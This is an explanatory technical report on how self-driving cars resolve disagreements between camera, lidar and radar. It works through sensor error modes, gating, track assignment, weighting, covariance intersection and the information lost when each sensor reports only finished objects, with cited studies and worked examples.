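# How self-driving cars resolve disagreements between cameras, lidar and radar

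## What cameras, lidar and radar report and how they can disagree

A self-driving car usually senses the road with cameras, lidar and radar. Sensor fusion combines their reports into one description of the surroundings, which the car uses to steer and brake. Many developers fit more than one kind of sensor because each depends on different physics and fails in different conditions. For the same reason, the sensors sometimes disagree. A radar may report an obstacle where the camera image shows open road, or a lidar may place a parked van several metres nearer than the camera does. The fusion software then has to choose one answer within a fraction of a second, often with no way to check which sensor is right.

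### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches each pixel. It is the only one of the three sensors that can tell a red traffic light from a green one. It does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it from geometry, such as how large a car appears or where its wheels meet the road.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times each return, the part of the pulse that a surface reflects back. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a return that arrives after two thirds of a microsecond has made a 200-metre round trip to a surface 100 metres away. Pulses in many directions give a point cloud, a set of measured positions in three dimensions. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from a research car whose lidar turns ten times a second and takes a reading every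 0.2 degrees horizontally. At 100 metres, neighbouring readings are about 35 centimetres apart.

Automotive radar transmits radio waves at about 77 gigahertz in short chirps, during which the frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency. The distance to the object is r = cΔf/(2S), where Δf is the difference between the two frequencies, c is the speed of light and S is the rate at which the frequency rises. Motion towards or away from the radar also shifts the signal slightly from one chirp to the next (the Doppler effect), so the radar can measure speed without comparing positions over time. But it measures only radial speed, the part of the motion along the line of sight, which is almost zero for a cyclist crossing straight ahead of the car.

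Radar is much weaker on direction. *Diffusion-Based mmWave Radar Point Cloud Enhancement Driven by Range Images* (2025) gives the angular resolution as λ/(N<sub>T</sub>N<sub>R</sub>d cos θ), where λ is the wavelength, N<sub>T</sub> and N<sub>R</sub> are the numbers of transmitting and receiving antennas, d is their spacing and θ is the angle from straight ahead. Three transmitters and four receivers at half-wavelength spacing give a resolution of about 9.5 degrees, and radars with more antennas do better. At 100 metres, 9.5 degrees spans about 17 metres, which is more than four motorway lanes. Two cars side by side within that width appear as one unless they differ in distance or speed.

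### Typical errors

A sensor can fail to report a real object, which is called a miss, or report an object that is not there, which is called a ghost.

Cameras err mostly by missing objects. Low sun, darkness, raindrops on the lens and condensation remove the contrast that recognition depends on. A camera can also miss an object that is in focus, because recognition networks learn from labelled examples, and an overturned trailer or a mattress on the road may resemble too few of them to be detected.

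Fog reduces contrast in camera images and weakens lidar returns. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a simulated driving dataset, models camera contrast as falling by a factor of exp(−αd) over a distance d. Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so its return falls by a factor of exp(−2αd). In the dataset's densest fog, where visibility is 50 metres, α is 0.06 per metre. A car 30 metres ahead then keeps about 17% of its contrast in the camera image, but its lidar return drops to under 3% of its clear-air strength. Fog hardly affects radar, because radar's wavelength of about 4 millimetres is far larger than fog droplets of 1 to 40 micrometres. Panwar and colleagues therefore assumed that radar works in fog and left its data unchanged, so the dataset does not test that assumption.

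Fog also sends light back, which adds false lidar points close to the sensor. These can replace the real ones in the output, since a typical lidar outputs only the two or three strongest peaks along each ray. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by parking cars 10 to 20 metres from a lidar, blowing artificial fog into the gap and recording the whole light signal before any selection of peaks. Among rays that hit an object, the true return was one of the three strongest peaks on 65.8% where the fog left 40 to 70% of the cars' clear-air return strength, and on 34.9% where it left less than 40%. A dense patch of fog directly in front of a car, as in this test, is a harder case than thin, even mist. Rain, snow and spray scatter laser light too, and very dark surfaces absorb it, so a black car can return fewer points than a white one at the same distance.

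Radar works in bad weather and darkness but produces many ghost targets, which are detections where there is no object. Radio waves bounce off the road, guardrails and other vehicles, and signals that return by an indirect path arrive late and from the wrong direction. *DoGFlow* (2025) reports that this causes both ghost targets and contradictory speeds for points on the same vehicle. The problem is especially bad in tunnels. In *Ghost Points Matter* (2025), reflections from the tunnel's surfaces produced radar points outside the road, and the radar provided no height data that might have helped to trace them.

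What radar detects also depends on an object's material. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), which announced a larger role for the radar in its cars, conceded "how strange the world looks in radar". According to the passage quoted by Gizmodo Australia, metal acts like a mirror, people appear partly translucent, and wood or painted plastic is almost as transparent as glass. A drink can with its hollow end towards the car can look like a large obstacle.

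Radar also has trouble telling stationary metal objects apart. A moving car approaches every stationary object straight ahead at the car's own speed, so a stalled lorry, a bridge and an overhead sign all show the same radial speed. A radar that does not measure height has little else to distinguish them by.

### From return to detection to track

To detect a van stopped 80 metres ahead, the radar first sorts the energy it receives into a grid of distance against speed. Noise fills every cell, so the software needs a threshold to separate objects from it. The usual method slides a window across the grid and adjusts the threshold to the background noise, as *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026) explains for drones that carry the same type of radar. The van fills several cells, so a clustering step groups them. *Anchor-Based AI Approach for Pre-Crash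 Object Detection Utilizing Micro-Doppler Signatures* (2026) places this step directly after the threshold. The result is a detection, which is one sensor's report that an object is present at one moment, with a position and usually a class and a score.

Lidar software produces a detection by picking peaks from the returning light, turning them into points and fitting a box around the points that belong together. A neural network detects objects in the camera image and outputs boxes, each with a class such as "van" and a score between 0 and 1, and the software drops boxes below a chosen score. When successive detections appear in places that fit a single moving object, the software joins them into a track with an estimated position and velocity.

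All three routes contain a threshold, and lowering it reduces misses but lets more ghosts through. When a camera reports no van, its image may have shown no trace of one, or there may have been a box with a score just under the threshold.

### Three places to combine the data

Fusion can happen before or after these decisions. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, write the options as formulas. Let D₁, D₂ and D₃ be the raw data of three sensors, E the step that extracts features, H the step that turns features into objects, G the fusion step and Z the result. In slightly simplified form:

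- Raw-data fusion (early or low-level): Z = H(E(G(D₁, D₂, D₃)))
- Feature-level fusion (mid-level): Z = H(G(E(D₁), E(D₂), E(D₃)))
- Object-level fusion (late or high-level): Z = G(H(E(D₁)), H(E(D₂)), H(E(D₃)))

The three types of fusion differ in what the fusion step receives from each sensor. In raw-data fusion, it receives measurements such as pixel values and lidar points, before any software has identified objects. In feature-level fusion, which Wei and colleagues call the most widely used approach, it receives the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes from each sensor's data. In object-level fusion, it receives finished detections or tracks, because software has already identified objects separately in each sensor's data.

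Some designs do not fit a single fusion level. PointPainting, a method from 2020, runs a network over the camera image and attaches the resulting class scores to the lidar points before a second network detects objects. Wei and colleagues list it under early fusion but note that others place it between the first two levels.

Carmakers buy sensors from many suppliers, so the boundary also has a technical standard. The current version, from the international standards body ISO (2026), covers links at the level of objects, features and detections and treats raw data as a separate layer. Its vocabulary differs from that of most research. The previous edition, ISO (2023), defined a detection as something based on a single measurement in the sensor's own coordinates, which is closer to one radar point than to "a van". It defined a "feature" as something based on several measurements, which is unrelated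 to the features in a neural network. Under the object-level part of the current standard, also from ISO (2026), a sensor can report free space as well as vehicles, road markings and fixed objects. This matters when sensors disagree, because a camera's report that a lane is clear is stronger evidence than a list with no object in it.

### Five kinds of disagreement

Sensors can contradict each other about five things.

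1. Existence. The radar reports an object in the lane and the camera reports the lane as clear. Either the radar has produced a ghost or the camera has a miss.
2. Class. A van has a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its rear doors. The camera network reports a cyclist, and the lidar software reports a flat surface the size of a van.
3. Position or size. At dusk the camera software places the car ahead at 60 metres, judging by its apparent size, while the lidar measures 52.
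4. Velocity. A car drives beside a guardrail, and a reflected radar path gives it one speed while its change of position between lidar sweeps gives another.
5. Time of measurement. A car cuts in from the next lane. The camera image is a tenth of a second older than the lidar sweep, so the two sensors place the car differently, and each is right for its own moment.

A disagreement between sensors about whether an object exists is more serious than a disagreement of a few metres about where it is, because it affects whether the car should brake at all rather than just how hard.

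### Real and apparent contradictions

Some disagreements disappear once the software accounts for where and when each sensor was measuring. The simulated car in *FogDrive* has a 150-metre radar range and a 120-metre lidar range, so a lorry 135 metres ahead will appear only in the radar data. The missing lidar return is not evidence that the lorry is absent. Other vehicles can also block one sensor but not another. Radio waves bounce under and past cars, as Inverse's *Radar in Tesla's Autopilot Update will See Beyond Human Eyes* reported, so a radar can detect a vehicle that the car in front completely hides from the camera.

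A delay between sensors causes an error in position. If the car closes on an object at 20 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds shifts the object's measured position by 2 metres. A shared clock does not remove the problem, because a rotating lidar scans different parts of the scene at different moments. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) recorded passing road users at several delays, using a roadside installation with two lidars and three cameras. It then projected the lidar points onto each road user's outline in the camera image and chose the best delay for each camera separately.

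Calibration is the measured position and angle of each sensor relative to the others, and their relative timing. The effect of an angle error grows with distance. An error of 3 degrees shifts a point 50 metres away by 2.6 metres, which is most of a lane. *FlowCalib* (2026) compared turning the lidar by 3 degrees with turning the camera by 3 degrees the other way. The mismatch between the sensors was identical, but the object detector lost most of its performance only when the lidar was turned, apparently because it took its geometry mainly from the lidar. The size of a mismatch is therefore not enough to determine which sensor has moved or how much harm the error does. A knock or a repair can shift a sensor at once, while vibration and ageing do so slowly. Possenti and colleagues consider slow drift especially insidious because the car keeps driving while its sensors move out of alignment.

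Before fusion software treats a difference between reports as a contradiction, it should convert all reports to the same time and coordinate system and check whether each sensor could have detected the object. It must also work out which reports concern the same object. This step is called association, and it usually uses a gate, which is a limit on how far apart two matching detections can be.

### A running example

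This report uses one example to compare the methods for settling disagreements. A car is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Its radar reports a stationary object 120 metres ahead in its lane, but its camera reports that the lane is empty.

The object may be a ghost, or something harmless such as an overhead sign or a drink can. It may also be a stalled lorry that the camera cannot see in the glare of a low sun, or an overturned trailer that the camera's network does not recognise. Sometimes the sensors may only seem to contradict each other. If the radar has shifted by one degree, a lorry parked on the hard shoulder appears 2 metres to the side of its true position, possibly inside the lane.

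At this speed the car will reach the object in four seconds. Firm braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 75 metres, so the software has about a second and a half to collect more evidence before it must start braking. That may not be enough. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) relays Tesla's account that a sign on a rise in the road, or a bridge where the road dips beneath it, can appear to be on a collision course with the car, and that by the time the slope changes and the car could tell the difference, it is too late to brake. A lidar would add a third report, but not always an independent one. Wei and colleagues rate both cameras and lidar as poor in fog, so fog that hides a lorry from the camera may also hide it from the lidar.

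## How object-level fusion works

In object-level fusion, a central program receives a finished list of objects from each sensor. It converts the lists to the same coordinates and the same moment, works out which entries could describe the same object, pairs them, merges each pair, and then decides what to do with the entries left over. Any of these steps can reveal a disagreement between sensors or remove it without any record of it in the result.

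Each object is described by a short list of values. *HiLO* (Osterburg, Albers and colleagues, 2025) uses ten: two each for position, size and velocity, one each for heading and class, and two scores for how likely it is that the object exists and that its class is right. Each measured quantity also has a variance (the square of the standard deviation), which indicates how far off it is likely to be. Sharing only these lists lets a supplier deliver a finished detector without disclosing the network inside it, which suits carmakers that buy sensors from several suppliers. *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm for Multi-Source Bird's Eye View* (Fadili, Lecrosnier and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to fuse objects rather than features.

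### Converting the lists to one place and time

A radar reports a distance r and an angle θ, which give a position x = r cos θ ahead of the radar and y = r sin θ to the side. The program then rotates and shifts this position to account for the radar's angle and location on the car. HiLO expresses every sensor's positions relative to the point on the road below the middle of the rear axle. The program must also convert the uncertainty. A radar's error is small along the line of sight and large across it, so for an object diagonally ahead the likely positions form a tilted ellipse. HiLO's format has only one variance for x and one for y, so it cannot record the tilt.

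Camera objects are harder to fuse because their distances are only estimates. The camera software can give these estimates a large variance. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids estimating distance. It leaves the camera's boxes in the image, projects the lidar and radar objects into the image, and looks for overlaps.

The lists also date from different moments. To align them, fusion software often assumes that each object keeps a constant velocity and predicts its position at a common time. If the car ahead is braking at 6 metres per second squared, that assumption puts it 0.75 metres too far ahead after half a second. To handle late data, the program that Fadili and colleagues built keeps a history of its estimates, so it can go back to the moment of a late measurement, add it, and recompute everything up to the present. It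 discards measurements that are more than half a second old.

### Gating

The next step is to rule out pairs of entries that are too far apart to be the same object. A fixed limit in metres is the simplest gate, but 6 metres is a large error for a radar and an ordinary one for a camera. Many programs therefore use the Mahalanobis distance, which scales the difference between two measurements by the uncertainty of that difference. For a single quantity such as range, its square is

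d² = (x₁ − x₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two measurements and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. For several quantities at once, covariance matrices P₁ and P₂ replace the variances. They also record how errors in different quantities go together, and the formula becomes d² = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ(P₁ + P₂)⁻¹(x₁ − x₂). If the errors follow a normal distribution and the reported uncertainties are correct, 95% of true pairs have a d² below 3.84 for one quantity, or below 5.99 for two. Those values serve as the gate. A 95% gate will therefore reject one true pair in twenty even when everything works.

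Suppose a camera places a car at 50 metres with a standard deviation of 5 metres, and a radar places it at 44 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Then d² = 36 / (25 + 0.25) = 1.43. This is well inside the gate, so the program treats the two entries as one car.

If the camera software reports the same 50 metres but wrongly gives its standard deviation as 1 metre, then d² = 36 / (1 + 0.25) = 28.8. The entries fail the gate, and the program lists one car as two. The measurements are the same in both cases, so the reported uncertainty determines whether the program notices a disagreement. The split also leaves the radar's car at 44 metres without confirmation from the camera, and a program that brakes only for objects confirmed by two sensors may ignore it.

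Reporting too much uncertainty causes the opposite error. With a camera standard deviation of 5 metres, the gate accepts anything within 9.8 metres of the radar's position, which is enough to merge two cars in slow traffic.

Fadili and colleagues measured what happens when the gate ignores uncertainty. They took the true boxes of about 145,000 objects in nuScenes, a public set of recorded city drives, and added random errors to produce two imperfect lists. One standard method pairs boxes only if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. It paired the boxes correctly when the basic position error was 0.2 metres. When that error rose to 0.5 metres, with larger errors in size and heading as well, precision (the share of reported objects that are correct) fell to 50%, because nearly every object appeared twice. A fixed 3-metre limit did better, but the precision of one version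 still fell from 98% to 78% as the basic error rose from 0.2 metres to 1 metre. A method that accounted for the uncertainties stayed at 99.5% or above throughout.

That method had one unrealistic advantage in the test. Fadili and colleagues generated the errors themselves, so they could give the program the correct uncertainty for every box, whereas a real camera network has to estimate it.

### Assignment

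Several entries may pass the gate for the same object, so the program needs a rule for choosing between them. Taking the closest pair first can go wrong. Say a radar reports cars at 40 and 46 metres, a camera places the same two cars at 36 and 42.5 metres, and the combined standard deviation is 3 metres. The squared distances are:

| | Radar, 40 m | Radar, 46 m |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, 36 m | 1.8 | 11.1 |
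| Camera, 42.5 m | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The two closest detections are the camera's at 42.5 metres and the other sensor's at 40 metres. If the program pairs them, the remaining detections, at 36 and 46 metres, are too far apart to pass the gate, so it ends up with three cars. Pairing 36 with 40 and 42.5 with 46 gives the right answer, which is two cars that the camera places about 4 metres too near.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost without trying every combination. Two lists of ten objects already have 3.6 million combinations. Osterburg and colleagues instead use the auction algorithm in the conventional program they compare with HiLO. They also set the cost of leaving an entry unpaired to the gate value. In the example, the correct pairing has a total cost of 1.8 + 1.4 = 3.2, while the closest pair plus one unpaired entry has a total cost of 0.7 + 3.84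 = 4.54.

Liu and colleagues run the assignment in three stages. They first pair lidar objects with those from BEVFusion, a neural network that has already combined camera and lidar features. They then attach radar objects, which must also agree in velocity, and finally camera boxes. The first stage penalizes pairs that differ in class or size. This helps avoid matching a pedestrian with the car beside them, but it can also turn a disagreement about an object's class into one about whether an object exists. If one detector labels a van as a bus, the penalty may prevent the match, and the van then appears twice.

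One-to-one assignment also works poorly when a sensor detects the same object more than once. A long lorry can produce two radar detections, one from the cab and one from the trailer, but only one of them can pair with the camera's detection of the lorry.

### Merging positions and speeds

Once two entries are a pair, the standard way to merge them is inverse-variance weighting, which gives each measurement a weight of one over its variance:

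x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

In the example with the camera at 50 ± 5 metres and the radar at 44 ± 0.5 metres, the weights are 0.04 and 4. The merged range is (2 + 176) / 4.04 = 44.06 metres, which is 6 centimetres more than the radar measurement, with a standard deviation just under 0.5 metres.

Most trackers do the same calculation with a Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting where each object will be and correcting the prediction with new measurements. The corrected estimate is x = x₁ + K(x₂ − x₁), where the gain K is σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²). If x₁ is the camera's 50 metres, K is 0.99 and the result is again 44.06 metres.

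The formula for σ² contains the two variances but not the two measurements, so the merged range would have had the same standard deviation if the camera had reported 44 metres instead of 50. Software that receives only the merged object cannot detect that the sensors' measurements differed by 6 metres.

To address this, Liu and colleagues check each sensor's value against the merged result. They square the distance between the two, divide it by the variance of the merged result alone, and flag the object as ambiguous if the answer exceeds a limit. That variance is small whenever one sensor is precise, so the limit is easily exceeded. For the camera and radar above, with equal weights, the check gives about 71, far over the limit of 3.84, although a 6-metre error is quite normal for that camera. The check will catch real conflicts, but planning software may have to ignore many of its flags.

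### Errors that sensors share

Inverse-variance weighting assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent. If each sensor has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the formula gives a merged standard deviation of 0.71 metres, because independent errors partly cancel. If both sensors make the same error, nothing cancels and the true figure is still 1 metre, so the merged estimate looks more certain than it is. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, warns of this overconfidence wherever software merges the outputs of separate filters. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) adds that independence routinely fails when several machines pool their estimates.

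*Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), a paper on drones tracking obstacles at sea, lists several causes of shared errors: shared starting information, overlapping observations, common motion models and information relayed from one machine to another. Most of these also occur within a single car. For example, if the camera tracker and the radar tracker both assume constant velocity, both will place a braking car too far ahead.

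Errors can also repeat over time within one sensor. Suppose a camera network mistakes an unusually small car for a normal-sized one and therefore places it too far away in every frame. A tracker that averages 25 frames as if their errors were independent will cut its estimated standard deviation from 5 metres to 1 metre, although the actual error hasn't shrunk. This can produce the false 1-metre figure that split one car into two.

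The best-known remedy is covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed in the 1990s. It merges two estimates without any knowledge of how their errors are related:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

Here ω is a number between 0 and 1, which the program usually chooses to minimize the merged uncertainty. Ordinary weighting adds the full information from both estimates, measured by the inverses of their covariance matrices. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead, so the same information cannot count twice. Given two copies of one estimate, it returns the original uncertainty, while ordinary weighting halves the variance.

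Covariance intersection wastes some real information. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) shows that with a single quantity, the method just picks the more precise estimate. Given the camera's estimate of 50 metres and the radar's more precise 44, it would return 44 and ignore the camera. The method gains most when each estimate is precise where the other is poor. This is nearly true of cameras and radars, since a camera is good at measuring direction and a radar at measuring distance. Suppose the camera's standard deviation is 5 metres along the road and 0.5 metres across it, and the radar's is the reverse. Covariance intersection then gives a standard deviation of 0.7 metres in both directions. Ordinary weighting gives 0.5 metres, which is correct only if the errors are independent.

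Covariance intersection has two limits that matter for cars. Forsling and colleagues point out that its guarantee holds only if neither input understates its own uncertainty, so the guarantee also fails if a camera reports an uncertainty of 1 metre when its errors are nearer 5. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that the method gives the tightest safe bound for two estimates with completely unknown correlations, but not necessarily for three or more, such as those from a car's camera, lidar and radar.

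Osterburg and colleagues use a cruder correction in their conventional program. They add a fixed extra variance for each type of sensor before merging, and tune its size using recorded drives.

### Priority rules

A simpler way to settle a disagreement is to decide in advance which sensor to trust for each attribute. A common rule takes position from lidar, speed from radar and class from the camera, since each sensor is usually the best for that attribute. The rule doesn't require uncertainty estimates, and an engineer can tell afterwards which sensor each value came from. *Centralised and Decentralised Sensor Fusion-Based Emergency Brake Assist* (Deo, Palade and Huda, 2021) used a rule of this kind for position. When a camera box and a projected lidar box overlapped by more than 70%, the program kept the lidar box.

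Fixed rules break when the preferred sensor is the one that is wrong:

- Position from lidar fails when fog adds false points.
- Speed from radar fails for a cyclist crossing the road, whose radial speed is almost zero. Liu and colleagues turn radial speed into a velocity by pointing it along the line of sight, so the cyclist appears to be almost stationary.
- Class from the camera fails for a van with a photograph of a cyclist on its doors.

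Liu and colleagues turn the fixed order of priority into adjustable weights. For each attribute, a sensor's weight is the product of five factors: a fixed preference (lidar for geometry, radar for velocity, camera or BEVFusion for class), the sensor's past reliability, its confidence in the detection, its uncertainty, and its agreement with the current estimate. Another sensor can therefore outweigh the one that normally has priority.

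The agreement factor is exp(−d²). It falls to 0.24 for a squared distance of 1.43, and to 0.02 at the edge of a 95% gate. This works well if the current estimate is right, but that estimate starts from lidar and BEVFusion, which also depends on lidar. If fog distorts the lidar data, a radar with the correct position loses nearly all of its weight. The program also lowers the reliability record of any sensor that repeatedly fails the check, so the radar starts the next disagreement at a disadvantage even though it was right in the last one. If each new frame counts for a tenth of the record, ten failures in a row reduce it to about a third of its former value.

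### Class, existence and deletion

Classes such as "van" and "SUV" can't be averaged, so programs usually choose between them by voting. Liu and colleagues multiply each sensor's probability for a class by the sensor's weight and add the results. In one of their recorded scenes, an object was classified as a van from the camera data and as an SUV from the lidar data. With illustrative weights of 0.6 for the camera and 0.4 for the lidar, and probabilities for "van" of 0.8 and 0.3, the total for "van" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. The program chose "van" and recorded both classifications so that later software could detect the conflict.

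Disagreements about whether an object exists are harder to resolve, because a sensor that misses an object sends nothing to compare. When the radar reports the object 120 metres ahead on the motorway but the camera does not, there is no second entry to gate, pair or average, so none of the formulas above applies. The outcome depends entirely on the rule for unmatched entries, and recent designs have opposite rules.

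Deo and colleagues' program outputs an object only if both sensors report it, so it drops the lorry or ghost at 120 metres and the car does not brake. Liu and colleagues keep an unmatched radar or lidar object and label it as coming from a single source. An unmatched camera box has no distance, so they keep it in the image data and leave it off the obstacle map unless another detector supplies a position. If only the camera recognised an overturned trailer, the map would show an empty lane.

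Requiring two sensors to report an object before accepting it removes most ghosts (detections of objects that aren't there), but then every miss by one sensor becomes a miss by the whole system. Accepting an object that only one sensor reports avoids these misses but lets more ghosts through. More careful programs calculate an existence probability or use Dempster-Shafer belief masses instead of counting sensors, but they also can't use weak evidence that fell below a sensor's detection threshold, because it never reaches them.

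A tracker typically confirms a new object after several detections, say three in five frames, and deletes it after a run of frames without any. At 20 frames per second, confirmation takes at most a quarter of a second, which is acceptable when the car has a second and a half before it must brake. This removes false detections that flicker, but not a bridge or a drink can that the radar detects in every frame. The deletion rule also has to allow for what each sensor can detect. If the tracker counts every empty camera frame against an object, it can delete a lorry that the radar has tracked all along, just because low sun is blinding the camera.

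Deo and colleagues compared two ways to combine camera and lidar detections. Their "centralised" version merged the detections and then tracked the result, while their "decentralised" version tracked each sensor's objects first and then merged the tracks. They tested both as the input to an emergency braking warning, using KITTI, an older public set of recorded drives in Germany. Tracking first raised mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100, from about 60 to 67 on average over eight drives. When one detector lost an object for a few frames, its tracker filled the gap, so there were still two tracks to merge. Tracking first was also slower, because the tracking filter took about 16 milliseconds and had to run twice. Speed fell from about 32 to 20 frames per second on an ordinary processor, but only from 46 to 42 on a faster machine with a graphics card.

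### Results with real detectors

The near-perfect scores in the test by Fadili and colleagues came from lists that included every object, classified each one correctly and contained no ghosts. Fusion cannot fix much of what the test left out. They note that it cannot recover an object that every sensor misses, and that two ghosts that happen to match will merge into one. Even in their test, a poor sensor sometimes made results worse. Compared with using a precise list alone, merging it with a very noisy one reduced the average position error from 0.72 metres to 0.67 but increased the heading error from 3.1 degrees to 4.4. Correct weighting should not make a result worse than its better input, so the weights for heading were probably wrong.

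Liu and colleagues used the output of real detectors on nuScenes. When they pooled the detectors' lists, 25% of the entries were duplicates, and staged matching cut this to 0.7%. The program also resolved 91.7% of the contradictions about attributes such as class and heading. That figure covers only objects that at least two sources had reported, so it excludes disagreements about whether an object exists. The pooled lists contained 92.5% of the real objects and the merged list 89.2%, so merging lost about three real objects in a hundred, but it raised precision from 78.2% to 87.3%.

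Liu and colleagues found that the merged list recovered 74.6% of the objects that BEVFusion had missed, while the pooled lists recovered 36.5%. They attribute the difference to better use of complementary detections, but this is hard to explain because pooling discards no detections. The merged boxes may have been accurate enough to count as correct where the separate ones were not, though this would have to explain why the recovery rate doubled. The overall gain in detection accuracy was small. The full program scored 70.9 in mean average precision, while BEVFusion, one of its inputs, scored 70.2 by itself.

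HiLO replaces the hand-written steps with a small neural network, a transformer. Instead of gating and assignment, it compares all the sensors' detections with one another at once. It then fills each of 20 output slots with either a merged object or "no object". Osterburg and colleagues trained it on 1.85 million samples, split about evenly between motorways and cities. They recorded these with an Opel Insignia that had a front camera and four corner radars, and used lidar only to establish where the objects were.

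The comparison used the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct objects, FP the number of ghosts and FN the number of misses.

| Method | Motorway F1 (%) | City F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 43.2 | 28.3 |
| Kalman filter with extra variance per sensor | 46.7 | 29.4 |
| HiLO | 69.1 | 44.3 |

Allowing for overconfident sensors helped, but by much less than replacing the whole procedure with a trained network. The scores were low partly because the test was strict. The overlap between a merged box and the true one had to be at least half the total area the two covered. If the box for a 4.5-metre car is more than 1.5 metres too far forward, it fails the test and counts as both a missed car and a false detection. Osterburg and colleagues also restarted the Kalman filter for every sample so that neither method could use earlier samples, which takes away an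 advantage the filter would have in a car.

HiLO depended more on its training data than the Kalman filter with extra variance did. When Osterburg and colleagues trained HiLO on city drives and tested it on motorways, its score fell from 69.1 to 47.7. The Kalman filter's score, tuned and tested the same way, fell only from 46.7 to 45.9.

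## What is lost when each sensor reports only finished objects

The evidence that a sensor's software discards before it sends its object list would sometimes have settled a disagreement.

### What the software discards

SECOND, a lidar detector that many fusion tests use as a starting point, produces 70,400 candidate boxes per sweep, according to *CLOCs* (Pang, Morris and Radha, 2020). Each box has a score, and most contain no object. To shorten the list, the detector first deletes boxes that score below a threshold. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-scoring box wherever several overlap, but this can also delete the box around a real car that stands partly behind another.

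Even the objects that a sensor does report lose detail. For one recorded scene, *CLOCs-R* (Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal, 2026) reports about 2,000 lidar points on a car 14 metres away and 39 on a car 63 metres away. In a list of finished objects, each car becomes a single box. If a lorry carries pipes that stick out 2 metres behind it, the box may end at the tailgate, and the few lidar points on the pipes are lost. Radar loses detail in a similar way when it reports only one velocity per object. Returns from one car have nearly the same speed, while a mixture of returns from a car and a guardrail does not, and a single velocity hides that difference.

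A single class label also hides how close the decision was. Suppose that, for the van with a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its doors, the camera network gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.55 and "van" 0.40, while the lidar software gives "cyclist" 0.05 and "van" 0.90. A fusion program that receives only the top labels has one vote for each class, but if it receives the probabilities, it can multiply them, and "van" comes out at about 92%, assuming the two classes were equally likely beforehand and the errors are independent.

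Many object lists also leave out free space, so a camera with a clear view of an empty road and a camera blinded by a low sun can send the same empty list.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory has a theorem about such losses, the data-processing inequality. Processing a measurement can preserve what it reveals about the world or lose some of it, but can never add to it. Let X be the state of the road, D a sensor's raw data and L the object list that software computes from D. Then

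I(X; L) ≤ I(X; D)

where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

A sensor's object list loses no relevant information if it keeps everything in the sensor data that bears on what the car needs to know. To decide whether an object exists at a particular place, the car needs only the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are if the object is there than if it is not. A list can therefore be short without losing relevant information, but information is lost when the sensor replaces that ratio with a decision to list the object or leave it out.

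The theorem concerns what an ideal program could do with the data, and a trained network may do much worse. When Pang and colleagues wrote in 2020, lidar-only detectors outperformed most networks that fused camera and lidar data on KITTI's public ranking, even though the fusion networks also had camera images.

### Three weak signals

Suppose the prior odds of an obstacle at some point on the road are 1 to 20. The camera, lidar and radar each provide weak evidence of it, with a likelihood ratio of 8. If the sensors' errors are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o).

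| Evidence used | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One sensor | 8/20 = 0.4 | 0.29 |
| Two sensors | 64/20 = 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Three sensors | 512/20 = 25.6 | 0.96 |

If each sensor applies a threshold of 0.5 to its own 0.29 probability of an obstacle, all three report nothing. The fusion program receives three empty lists and may treat them as evidence that the road is clear. Suppose each detector reports 90% of real obstacles and wrongly reports an obstacle in 1% of empty places. An empty list then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.99, or about 0.1, and three empty lists reduce the odds of an obstacle to about 1 to 19,000. The program would calculate that the road is almost certainly clear, even though the underlying measurements make an obstacle 96% probable.

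Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would make all three sensors report the obstacle. They would also report many ghosts, because five out of seven reports with a probability of 0.29 are false. The program can handle these if each report includes its probability, since it can calculate the likelihood ratio of 8 from 0.29 and the prior odds.

The figure of 0.96 depends heavily on the sensors making errors independently. A dense plume of spray might produce lidar and radar returns and also look solid to the camera network. If, because of such shared causes, the second and third sensors each multiply the odds by only 2, the odds are 8 × 2 × 2/20 = 1.6, a probability of 0.62. If all three sensors always make the same errors, the probability stays at 0.29.

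The same loss affects the motorway example, where only the radar reports an object. If the radar's likelihood ratio is 60, the radar alone raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.75. The camera network may have produced a box at that spot with a score just under its threshold and a likelihood ratio of 4, which would bring the combined probability to 0.92. Or the camera may have had a clear view of bare road, with a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which would bring it to 0.23. The camera's list is empty in both cases, so the fusion program cannot determine whether the camera's evidence is for or against braking.

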